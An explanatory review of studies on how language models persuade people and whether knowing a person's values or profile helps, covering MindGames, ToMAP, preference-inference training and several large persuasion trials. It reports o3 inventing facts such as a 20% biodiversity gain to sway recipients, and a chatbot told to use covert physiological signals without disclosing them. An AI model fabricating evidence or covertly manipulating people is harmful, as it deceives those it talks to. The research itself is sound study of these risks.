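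The table also shows that o3 asked nearly five questions per game. But it disclosed more than twice as many facts as people did, and in this game a disclosed fact can't be taken back. In one game, o3 opened by saying that proposal A would speed up development and raise public trust. It said so twice more, and didn't ask whether the bot counted these as advantages until its fourth message. The bot disliked both. Later o3 claimed that the effects on safety were about three times as large as the others. The game specifies only the direction of each effect, and the bot ignored the claim.

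A human persuader in a scenario about schools began by asking the bot what it was choosing and what it liked. The bot disliked all three attributes, including economic competitiveness. After an unsuccessful first attempt, the persuader pointed out that the bot's choice, option C, would raise competitiveness and that option A would lower it. The bot switched to A.

Moore and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge about minds. A causal model represents beliefs and wants as the causes of a person's choices, so a persuader can use it to work out which beliefs and wants it still needs to discover. An associative model links observable cues to likely responses. They suggest that o3 has only an associative model, which would be enough when the recipient's values are shown and the persuader has to match facts to them.

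### Failing to ask and failing to use the answers

Evidence in the 2025 paper complicates this explanation. o1-preview had the same weakness as o3. It persuaded the bot 78% of the time in the revealed version, but people beat it by 11 percentage points in the hidden version. Its first message disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while the models did so in 0% to 23%.

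People also made better use of the conversation than the models did. None of them had won after one message, but 20% had won by the third and 29% by the eighth and final message. The models won about as often with one message as with eight.

The researchers then tried several changes to the instructions for the hidden version and ran 20 games with each. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences made o1-preview ask more often but didn't improve its results. Showing it an example of a well-played game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%. Making it choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact raised the rate to 80%, about as high as when it could see everything.

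So o1-preview could find out what the bot valued and act on it, at least when the format required it to treat asking as a separate move. That would be surprising if it had no causal model at all. The result fits better with o1-preview having most of the necessary skill but not using it unprompted, although 20 games leave a wide margin of error, and some of the planning was built into the format.

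Models that don't write out long reasoning (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, Meta's open model) also asked more questions under the changed instructions, in some cases in every game, but won no more often. They persuaded the bot in at most 20% of games even when they could see its values, so they seem to have been unable to use the answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, improved only when it had to choose between asking and disclosing.

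### Persuading people

In Experiment 2, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people. Each recipient received values to act out, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and earned a dollar each time they chose the proposal that best fit those values. In Experiment 3, recipients used their own values. The researchers estimated these beforehand with a survey that asked whether each person would prefer an attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same. Nobody knew in advance whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

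| Recipient and persuader | Persuaded, hidden | Persuaded, revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, o3 | 51% of 43 games | 66% of 35 games |
| Assigned values, people | 34% of 44 games | 35% of 62 games |
| Own values, o3 | 43% of 23 games | 94% of 18 games |
| Own values, people | 37% of 57 games | 54% of 48 games |

People no longer had an advantage over o3 in the hidden version. o3 did slightly better in both experiments, though neither difference was statistically significant. In the revealed version, o3 was clearly ahead.

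o3 managed this while asking almost nothing. In the hidden version it asked 0.4 questions per game when recipients had assigned values and 0.6 when they had their own. It disclosed 4.4 and 5.1 facts. Human persuaders also asked far less than they had asked the bot, between one and two questions per game.

People may volunteer what a persuader needs, but this is probably not the main explanation. A recipient might reveal what she cares about by asking which option would do most for the environment, and recipients did keep disclosing facts even though persuaders asked for fewer. But if persuaders had used what they learned to choose the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot as well. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but its disclosures would have persuaded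 the bot only 2% of the time. The figures for human persuaders were 34% and 2%. Even in the revealed version, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 17% of games.

Part of the gap comes from ties. If the recipient in the AI policy example learns only that A speeds up development, A and C have equal scores. The bot stays with C, but a person may switch to A as the persuader wants, since she loses nothing by switching. In Experiment 2, people chose the same option the bot would have chosen in 61% of games and a different option with an equal score in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, they chose an option that, given all nine facts, fit their assigned values better than the one the bot would have chosen. Some games had an option that suited both sides better than the recipient's first choice.

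By this measure, persuasion didn't harm the recipients. But the bot is a low standard for comparison, because it too has only the information the persuader chose to reveal. The recipients' average bonus was nine cents, so they seldom found the best proposal for their values.

### Changing what the recipient values

The gap in persuasion rates between people and the bot grew when recipients used their own values. Over both versions of the game in Experiment 3, o3 persuaded 66% of recipients, but its disclosures would have persuaded the bot in 12% of games. Human persuaders persuaded 45% of recipients, with disclosures that would have persuaded the bot in 4% of games. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuaders were probably changing how much weight recipients gave to the attributes, as well as what recipients knew.

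In some conversations, the persuader gave the recipient a reason to count an attribute for less, or to see a drawback as an advantage, without disputing the facts about the proposals. In one from Experiment 2, a recipient preferred the school lunch plan that gave pupils more choice. o3 replied that too much choice leads children to pick less healthy food and throw more of it away, and the recipient switched to the other plan. In another, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. A human persuader in Experiment 3 told a recipient that safety could be improved later and that public trust would follow once people saw fast progress, and the recipient agreed with each point.

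o3 also made up facts. It told one recipient who cared most about the oceans that its preferred proposal would raise local biodiversity by at least 20%, and another that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The game contains no such details. A recipient who believed them would have changed her mind without any change in her values, and the bot, which registers only the nine official facts, would have stayed where it was. The estimate of her values is another weak point. The survey asked on a five-point scale how far she wanted each attribute to increase or decrease, but the researchers then reduced each answer to liking, disliking or indifference. If she cared ten times as much about the oceans as about jobs, the bot built from her answers would treat the two as equal. Some of what looks like a change in her values could therefore be invented evidence or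 a poor estimate of what she valued to begin with.

Moore and colleagues' own checks give little support to their further suggestion that o3 won by flooding people with information. Something about the content of o3's messages seems to have mattered more than the amount. In Experiment 2, o3's messages averaged about 250 characters and people's about 80 to 90. But when the researchers controlled for who was persuading and which version they were playing, longer messages were associated with less persuasion, and the number of different facts disclosed made no detectable difference.

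### How much the MindGames results can bear

The researchers excluded most of the games in their experiments with people. They dropped unfinished games and every game in which the recipient's first choice, before any persuasion, wasn't the one that scored highest under the values she was supposed to have. This removed 229 of 413 games in Experiment 2 and 276 of 422 in Experiment 3. Among the completed games in which o3 tried to persuade people with their own values, the first-choice rule removed 72% in the hidden version and 78% in the revealed one. o3's 94% success rate therefore comes from 17 successes in 18 games.

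A recipient excluded because her first choice didn't fit the scoring rule may not have been paying attention, or she may have valued something the survey missed. The exclusions left only games in which a simple utility function described the recipient well, which is when knowing that function should help a persuader most.

Moore and colleagues repeated their analysis with the mismatched recipients included. o3's lead over people in the revealed version remained in both experiments. In Experiment 3, o3 now beat people in the hidden version too, even after a correction for testing several hypotheses. But o3 no longer did significantly better when the recipient's values were revealed than when they were hidden. The jump from 43% to 94% is weak evidence that knowing a person's values made o3 more persuasive.

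Experiment 1 has more data, but its main problem is that the results are hard to interpret. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, so poor memory or weak multi-step planning could cause the same failures as a poor understanding of minds. The bot also never volunteered anything, which breaks the ordinary rules of conversation and may have put a model trained on cooperative human dialogue at a disadvantage. Finally, a person who checked 74 of GPT-4o's classifications found that it had missed 8 of 34 messages that disclosed facts. If that happened during a game with the bot, a persuader could say the right thing to no effect.

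OpenAI and its competitors have released much stronger models since April 2025, so o3's 6% doesn't describe them, especially as a change in format was enough to lift the older o1-preview to 80%. The finding that a persuader can do well with people while asking them almost nothing should last better, since it depends on the people as much as on the model.

### Training a persuader to track objections

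Developers can also train a model to take its audience into account. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained two small open models this way, one Qwen and one Llama, each with 3 billion parameters. The models tried to persuade other language models, which were instructed to oppose the claim at first.

Before each message, the persuader lists three objections that the recipient might have. A separate classifier then reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the recipient agrees with each objection. Han and colleagues tried asking the model to predict this, but it did badly. The persuader sees the objections and predictions, then writes its argument.

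Han and colleagues measure success by asking the recipient how strongly it agrees with the claim and with its opposite, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They ask about both because language models sometimes agree with a statement and also with its negation.

agreement = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A recipient that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has an agreement score of 0.25. The persuader learns through reinforcement learning, and its main reward is the increase in agreement divided by the largest increase still possible. Moving a recipient from 0.25 to 0.375 gives a reward of 0.125/0.75, or about 0.17. Moving one from 0.75 to 0.875 gives 0.125/0.25, or 0.5, because the last doubts are harder to remove.

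The next table shows how far, in percentage points of agreement, the Qwen persuader moved the recipient it had trained with, averaged over three collections of controversial claims.

| What the persuader had | Average shift |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.4 |
| Training alone | 14.7 |
| Training with a list of objections | 11.9 |
| Training with objections and predicted attitudes to them | 19.2 |
| Training with objections and the recipient's true attitudes | 19.4 |

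Persuaders did worse with a list of possible objections than with no list. The list helped only when they also knew which objections the recipient held, and a good prediction of those objections helped nearly as much as knowing the actual ones.

Adding objections and predicted attitudes to the prompt did little for models that had not been trained to use them. GPT-4o's score rose from 10.2 to 11.7, DeepSeek-R1's stayed at about 11, and untrained Qwen's fell slightly. In MindGames, by contrast, o3 and o1-preview used the bot's values very well as soon as they could see them. Those values determine exactly which facts to disclose. Knowing that someone half agrees with an objection isn't enough to determine what a persuader should write, and Han and colleagues' model had to learn from practice how to use that information.

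Some of what the Qwen persuader learned was specific to the recipient it trained with. Against a Llama recipient not used in its training, the version given objections and attitudes achieved an average shift of 11.3 points, compared with 12.9 for the version with training alone. Against Microsoft's Phi-4, the version given objections and attitudes barely beat the untrained model. The Llama persuader transferred better, and the objections and attitudes still helped it on average with both unfamiliar recipients.

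In longer conversations, the Qwen persuader kept shifting the recipient's opinion, while the version with training alone made little further progress after the first few turns. After ten turns, the Qwen persuader had moved the recipient about 11 points further than that version. It also conceded points, looked for common ground and answered objections in advance more often than before. Its model of the recipient covers only how far the recipient agrees with particular statements, not what the recipient wants, so it is closer to a running forecast of opinion than to a utility function.

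People took part in the study only as judges. They read 100 conversations and guessed each recipient's final opinion, and their guesses matched what the recipient had reported 78% of the time. This suggests that the reported opinions reflected what the recipients had written, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade a person.

### What a recipient's reactions add

Cheng and You train models in a setting based on the prosecutor and the judge, and they also compare existing models as persuaders. They test these models on 475 examples built from collections of real debates. The recipient, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, rates its support for each claim from 1 to 7. The persuader has the recipient's utility function from the start and can also observe the recipient's reactions over three rounds.

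DeepSeek-R1 moved the recipient by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's effect rose from 0.14 to 1.04 points, and GPT-4o's from 0.06 to 0.62. Stronger models also varied their messages more as the conversation went on. We would expect both results from a persuader that adapts to its audience, but also from one that simply has three arguments instead of one. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the models with a persuader that sends three messages without seeing the replies.

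The choice of recipient made an even larger difference. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved a model from the French company Mistral by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved the Llama model. An untrained 3-billion-parameter persuader moved the Mistral model by 1.21 points. A persuader can therefore score well on such a test because its audience is easily persuaded, regardless of how well it understands that audience.

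### Inferring preferences from choices

A model can also learn about someone by watching what she chooses instead of asking her. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with a flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or have no preference, which allows for 624 different users.

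In one round, the user picks a $750 direct flight that takes less than five hours instead of a $100 flight that takes over ten hours with two stops. She might hate stops, want a short journey, or even like expensive flights. The best strategy for an assistant is to keep every explanation that fits and use Bayes's rule to update the probability of each after every choice. Qiu and colleagues built a program that does this. It starts by assuming that all 624 users are equally likely. The researchers compared it with language models and with people who played the assistant, testing each on new sets of flights.

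| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned something from the user's first choice and little from the next four. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds. People improved more than most models but also ended far below the Bayesian program. Even that program was wrong about one time in five after seeing five choices, in a task with four features and a user whose preferences never changed.

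Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 76%, but only to 61% when they trained it instead to imitate an assistant that always recommended the right flight. An assistant that is always right must already know what the user wants, so imitating it can't teach a model to make a reasonable guess from partial evidence. The models also got better at recommending hotels and choosing products in a simulated web shop, though they hadn't been trained on either task.

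A modest amount of training could therefore correct these models' weak inference. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reanalyses three of the flight-booking models, separating what an assistant believes about the user from what it recommends. It concludes that the trained models are as Bayesian as their beliefs allow, which would mean that their remaining errors come mainly from inaccurate beliefs about the user rather than from a failure to act on those beliefs.

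The flight assistant only watches, but a persuader in MindGames must also choose its questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a way to teach a language model to do this. The teacher is a conventional program that picks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most (the one with the highest expected information gain) and updates its beliefs after each answer. The language model learns to imitate both the questions and the beliefs. In a film recommendation task, the teacher asks the user to choose between pairs of films and estimates how much weight she gives to each of eight features. The model learns to write down its estimate of those weights and a score for every candidate film, and then recommends the highest-scoring film.

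Suppose a persuader gives a 50% chance that a recipient likes fast development and a 90% chance that she likes public trust. If she answers truthfully, a question about development removes 1 bit of uncertainty and a question about trust removes about 0.47 bits, so a program that chooses the question removing the most uncertainty would ask about development. But if the proposals all affect development in the same way, her answer can't change which facts the persuader should disclose, so it would do better to ask about trust.

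All these users are simulated and answer honestly, and the assistant is trying to give them what they want. The same skill would also help a persuader trying to change what they want, but real people might then have a reason to hide their preferences.

### A picture of the user inside the model

A model may also store information about the person it is talking to without mentioning it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of an open Llama model. The probes could estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activity during a conversation. When the researchers altered the model's internal estimates, its answers changed, so the model was using the information.

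So a model that asks no questions may still be adapting to its audience, and counting questions, as MindGames does, would not detect this. But age and education are only rough guides to what someone wants. Two graduates of the same age can disagree about whether a school should serve meat, and a persuader would have to choose different facts for each.

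## Does knowing the person make AI persuasion work better, and does a wrong profile hurt it?

To measure how a profile affects persuasion, researchers have to vary what the persuader knows about the recipient and keep everything else the same. In the cleanest design, the same persuader gets accurate information about some recipients, no information about others, and wrong information about the rest. In the last case, called false personalisation, the persuader adapts the message to a profile that doesn't fit the recipient.

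Suppose an appeal moves readers by 6 points when its writer knows nothing about them and by 8 points when the writer has their profiles. The extra 2 points may come from the details in the profiles, or from picturing a particular reader, which may make people write appeals that work better on anyone. If readers who get an appeal written for someone else also move by 8 points, the details made no difference. If they move by only 5, the details did matter, and an appeal based on the wrong profile moves readers 1 point less than one that isn't personalised.

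Few trials include all three groups. Some compare a model that has a profile with a human persuader who doesn't, which changes both the persuader and the information they have. In a conversation, a persuader without a profile can still learn from what the recipient says, so a trial measures only what the profile adds to that.

### A small gain in a very large trial

In three experiments reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models. The model tried to move each person towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group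 that no model tried to persuade.

The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways:

- They added the person's initial rating, and her own written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models further on past conversations that came with this information and nine other facts about each person, such as age, gender, ideology and party.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to use all this information to predict which of several draft replies would persuade the person most. The persuader then sent that reply.

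Taken together, these methods raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64). The effect without personal information was 8.5 points, so the profile made the models about 5% more persuasive. No single method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Several other changes made a bigger difference.

| Change to the persuader | Gain, in percentage points | Effect without the change |
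|---|---|---|
| Information about the recipient | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Reward model without personal information, open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same, companies' own models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.6 |

The rows cover different sets of models, so the ranking is only rough. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o to post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

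The reward model in the second and third rows is a response model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This helped the open models about five times as much as personal information did. It helped the companies' own models much less, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing the best one made little difference.

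The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the entire benefit of personal information is roughly the gain expected from one or two more claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The link between claims and persuasion is partly a correlation, since telling a model to use facts may also change other things about its messages.

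Another instruction was to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Models given this instruction persuaded people less than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to someone's values may still work when a skilled persuader does it.

Conversation helped far more than a profile. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive. This advantage may come partly from adapting to what people say and partly from having more time and making more claims, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

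### What the 81% figure compares

A smaller trial, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), reported a figure that sounds far more impressive. In the trial, 900 people in the United States debated a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale.

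Salvi and colleagues found that debating GPT-4 when it had a profile of the person raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with debating a human who had no profile. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a person without a profile | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
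| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% increase therefore combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 a profile. To find the effect of the profile alone, we can divide the odds for GPT-4 with a profile by the odds without one. This gives 1.812/1.219, or about 1.49, an increase of 49%.

The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, the researchers published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected increase is 48.7% (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, *P* = 0.07). They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that the profile gave GPT-4 an additional advantage, and note the small number of debates in each condition.

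Suppose a participant has a 50% chance of ending up above some level of agreement after debating a person without a profile. The estimates imply that debating GPT-4 instead would raise this to 55% without a profile and 64% with one. If we hold the 55% fixed, the 64% could be anywhere from 54% to 74%, given the uncertainty about the profile's effect. The trial is therefore consistent with no benefit from the profile, and also with a much larger benefit than Hackenburg and colleagues found.

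Later papers sometimes misstate or omit the baseline for the 81.2% figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) gives it correctly in the introduction, but its sample-size calculation describes the 81.2% as an increase in the probability of persuasion "with personalization". The calculation converts that figure to an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations, which led to a target of about 731 participants. The 48.7% figure converts to 0.22, which would call for more than twice as many. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* also repeats the 81.2% without giving the baseline.

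Dalmiere and colleagues compared ways to train a model and personalised every model-written text, so their experiment can't measure what personalisation adds. It does show that personalising a text doesn't guarantee that it will persuade. Among their 835 participants, who read texts on ten political questions, GPT-4's personalised texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did.

It is unclear how the profile helped GPT-4 in the debates, if it did. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's writing with and without a profile. They suspect that the profile led it to raise different issues. Human debaters who received a profile did no better than those who didn't, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. They may not have had time to use the profile, since they had only three or four minutes for each stage of the debate and also had to read it.

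### Reviews and advertisements

Other research on tailored messages is also mixed. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four experiments by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people influenced them more than untailored ones. Other studies have found that tailoring has little or no benefit over a good general message.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives no separate estimate of what personalisation adds, because only one of its seven studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, personalised its messages. Across 12 comparisons from the seven studies, with 17,422 participants, language models were on average 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

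*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested advertisements that matched readers' personalities. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote one-line advertisements for a fictional phone, one for people high in openness (roughly, curiosity and a taste for new things) and one for people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions). Each of 400 participants rated one advertisement, written by either GPT-3.5 or a person, and later filled in a personality questionnaire.

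People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's openness advertisement higher ratings than other readers did. On a five-point scale, they rated their intention to buy the phone at 4.14, compared with 3.69 for others. People high in neuroticism gave the neuroticism advertisement lower ratings than others did, at 3.77 compared with 4.15, though this difference could be due to chance. An appeal to someone's worries may put them off the product even if it describes those worries correctly.

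These results are weaker evidence for personalisation than they look, because they compare different people reading the same advertisement. People who like new things may be keener on a new phone whatever the advertisement says. A better test would show the openness advertisement and an ordinary one to people with the same level of openness.

Meguellati and colleagues ran a second experiment with 800 people and no personal data. The advertisements used general appeals, such as expert endorsement or popularity. Participants preferred the AI advertisement to a human-made one 59% of the time, up from 51% in the first experiment. The increase doesn't show that general appeals work better than personal ones, because the second experiment also used newer models for the text, an image generator for the pictures, and different participants.

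### Appeals written for the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested all three kinds of message: personalised, generic and falsely personalised. Its two donation experiments had final samples of 658 and 642 people. Each participant saw six short fictional posts on one page, each asking for money for a different real American cancer charity. Participants each had a ten-cent bonus to divide between themselves and the charities, and the researchers passed the donations on.

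GPT-4.5 wrote three of the six posts and people wrote the other three. Each set had one generic post, one for the participant's own group and one for a different group. The researchers formed 24 groups from age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. The different group was a false profile that got all four traits wrong, so an older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants didn't know who had written a post or for whom.

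In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. Personalised posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. There is weak evidence that false personalisation lowered donations. When the researchers reanalysed donations as shares of each person's total giving, personalised posts received 3.8 percentage points more than falsely personalised ones, but the overall effect of personalisation narrowly missed statistical significance.

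For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 164 ordinary Americans to write posts and offered $10 to the writers of the ten most successful ones. They asked each writer to think about what would convince someone like themselves. GPT-4.5's posts were the same as before. This time, personalised posts raised more money than either of the other kinds.

| Second experiment | Right profile | No profile | False profile |
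|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the bonus given to a post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of people's posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| Reactions to GPT-4.5's posts, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Reactions to people's posts, from −1 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The gain in donations was in real money, but it was small. Personalised posts received an average of 1.37 cents and generic posts 1.11 cents. People were dividing the same ten cents between six posts, so the experiments don't show that personalisation would make anyone give more in total.

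It is also unclear why the gain appeared only in the second experiment. The new human writers are a natural explanation, since GPT-4.5's posts were identical in both experiments. The new participants or chance could also be responsible, because Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4.5 and people in how much personalisation raised donations.

A false profile affected ratings more consistently. In both experiments, participants rated GPT-4.5's posts as less persuasive and liked them less when the posts targeted the wrong group. With a correct profile, the model's posts were no more persuasive than generic ones.

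Participants didn't penalise human writers for a false profile in the same way, probably because the human writers adapted their posts less, so a post for the wrong group didn't seem out of place. The reactions in the second experiment fit this explanation. Human-written posts scored 0.43 with the group they were meant for and 0.41 with a different group, a difference that could easily be chance, while generic human-written posts scored 0.34. Imagining a reader like themselves may have helped these writers even when the actual reader was nothing like them. If the experiment hadn't included false profiles, the difference between 0.43 and 0.34 would have looked like a benefit of knowing the audience.

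The second experiment suggests that whether a charity with profiles of doubtful quality should personalise its posts depends on its goal. If it uses GPT-4.5 and wants readers to find its posts convincing, it should send generic ones, because a correct profile adds nothing and a false one makes them about 0.4 points less convincing. If it wants donations and takes the averages at face value, it should personalise even when most of its profiles are wrong. A correct profile raises donations by 2.6 percentage points and a false one lowers them by 0.1, so personalising would raise donations on average if more than about one profile in 25 were correct. In the first experiment, however, personalisation brought no clear gain. Real profiles are also more often partly wrong than wrong about everything.

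### Reading the recipient's body

Besides traits that stay fixed during a conversation, such as age, politics and religion, a persuader with sensors could track how someone reacts from moment to moment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensed but Not Told* with 24 people who wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size.

Each participant had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their stated opinions. In two conversations, the researchers passed the measurements to the model after every turn. They also told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, the model received neither the measurements nor these instructions. Between the second and third conversations, participants learned for the first time that the chatbot could use their signals.

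In the hidden half, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the disclosure, the difference shrank to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. The disclosure always came at the same point in the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also have contributed.

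Across both halves, people also shifted their opinions 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small. People moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them.

These results do not show that the model inferred anyone's emotions correctly, because the experiment did not compare its guesses with what people felt. The data were also crude. The headset reported heart rate only once a second, and the model received only a resting average and a measure of how much each signal had varied during the turn. A racing heart can come from anger, interest or the effort of speaking, and Wei and colleagues describe the signals as ambiguous.

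The instructions changed along with the signals, so either could have made the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers had earlier asked four specialists in human–computer interaction to judge whether replies adapted to emotion. The specialists saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, but in only 38 when it had the instruction alone and 7 when it had the signals alone. The combination changed how the model wrote, but its replies could have looked adapted to emotion even if it had misread every signal.

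A change in the chatbot's style, rather than any understanding of the recipient, might explain the result. When the chatbot had the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't. Its conversations were also slightly shorter when it had them. Participants may have preferred a chatbot that made statements to one that kept asking rhetorical questions.

A test with false information would help here, as it did with the donation appeals. The researchers could keep the instructions the same but give the model another person's heart rate and pupil size. If the model remained just as persuasive, its advantage would not depend on data about the person it was persuading.

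### Why the gains are often small

Suppose half of a town's voters care most about cost and half care most about fairness. An argument about cost moves the first group by 10 points and the second by 8, while an argument about fairness moves the first by 8 and the second by 10. A campaign that sends everyone the same argument moves opinion by 9 points on average. If it knows each voter's group, it can send each voter the more effective argument and move opinion by 10. Knowing the groups adds only one point because each argument works almost as well on one group as on the other.

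If the campaign's profiles are right with probability *q*, the average shift is 10*q* + 8(1 − *q*), which is 2*q* − 1 points more than the shift without profiles. In general,

gain from the profile = (2*q* − 1) × *h*

where *h* is half the difference between how far the right and the wrong argument move someone. With profiles that are right 60% of the time, the campaign in the example gains only 0.2 points.

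A small gain can therefore mean that people react alike or that the profile is poor. Hackenburg and colleagues' gain of 0.43 points could come from perfect profiles if the right argument moves people 0.86 points more than the wrong one. It could also come from profiles that are right 60% of the time if the difference is 4.3 points. We can't tell which from the average gain, just as we can't tell from the price a patient will pay for a treatment how much she values a cure and how likely she thinks it is.

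Hackenburg and colleagues take the first view and see their results as support for theories that different people respond to messages in similar ways. Their profiles were richer than most because they included each person's own reasons for their opinion. But people may have given the same reasons during the conversation, in which case the profile would have added little.

Coarse profiles more plausibly explain the results of the other trials. The opponents in the debates had six demographic facts. The donation experiments divided a six-point political scale into left and right, so a slightly left-leaning reader saw the same posts as a strongly left-leaning one. Political leaning may also be a poor predictor of what would persuade someone to support cancer research.

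The formula predicts that a false profile hurts as much as a correct one helps, but the donation experiments don't fit this. On ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, a false profile hurt and a correct one didn't help, while on donations in the second experiment the result was nearly the reverse. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that readers notice a message is meant for someone else and dislike it for that reason. It also assumes that the alternative to personalising is to send everyone one of the two tailored arguments, when a good generic message may be better than either.

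A generic message can also include both the cost and the fairness arguments. If the two together persuade a voter at least as much as the one she cares about would alone, the campaign doesn't need to know her group. This may be why models do well by making many claims. A model that gives 25 reasons is likely to include one that matters to the listener, even if it can't predict which one.

This approach works only if the extra reasons do no harm. In MindGames, where a single wrong fact could lead the recipient to choose a rival proposal, o3 did far better against the bot once it could see what the bot valued. Most political arguments carry less of this risk, because a listener can ignore a reason that doesn't interest her. Knowing the person should help more when the persuader has room for only one argument, or when the wrong argument would turn her against the idea.

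## Is there a fixed utility function to model?

A campaign that sorts voters into those who care about cost and those who care about fairness assumes that each voter has already decided how much the two matter to her. If she decides this while reading the campaign's message, she doesn't yet have a complete utility function for the campaign to discover.

Suppose a recipient rates two plans on speed and safety, where higher is better. Plan A gets 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and plan B gets 1 for speed and 2 for safety. If she weights both qualities equally, A wins by 4 to 3. If a persuader convinces her that safety should count three times as much as speed, B wins by 7 to 6, though she has learned nothing new about either plan. With a weight of 1 on speed and *w* on safety, A scores 3 + *w* and B scores 1 + 2*w*, so she prefers B when *w* is greater than 2.

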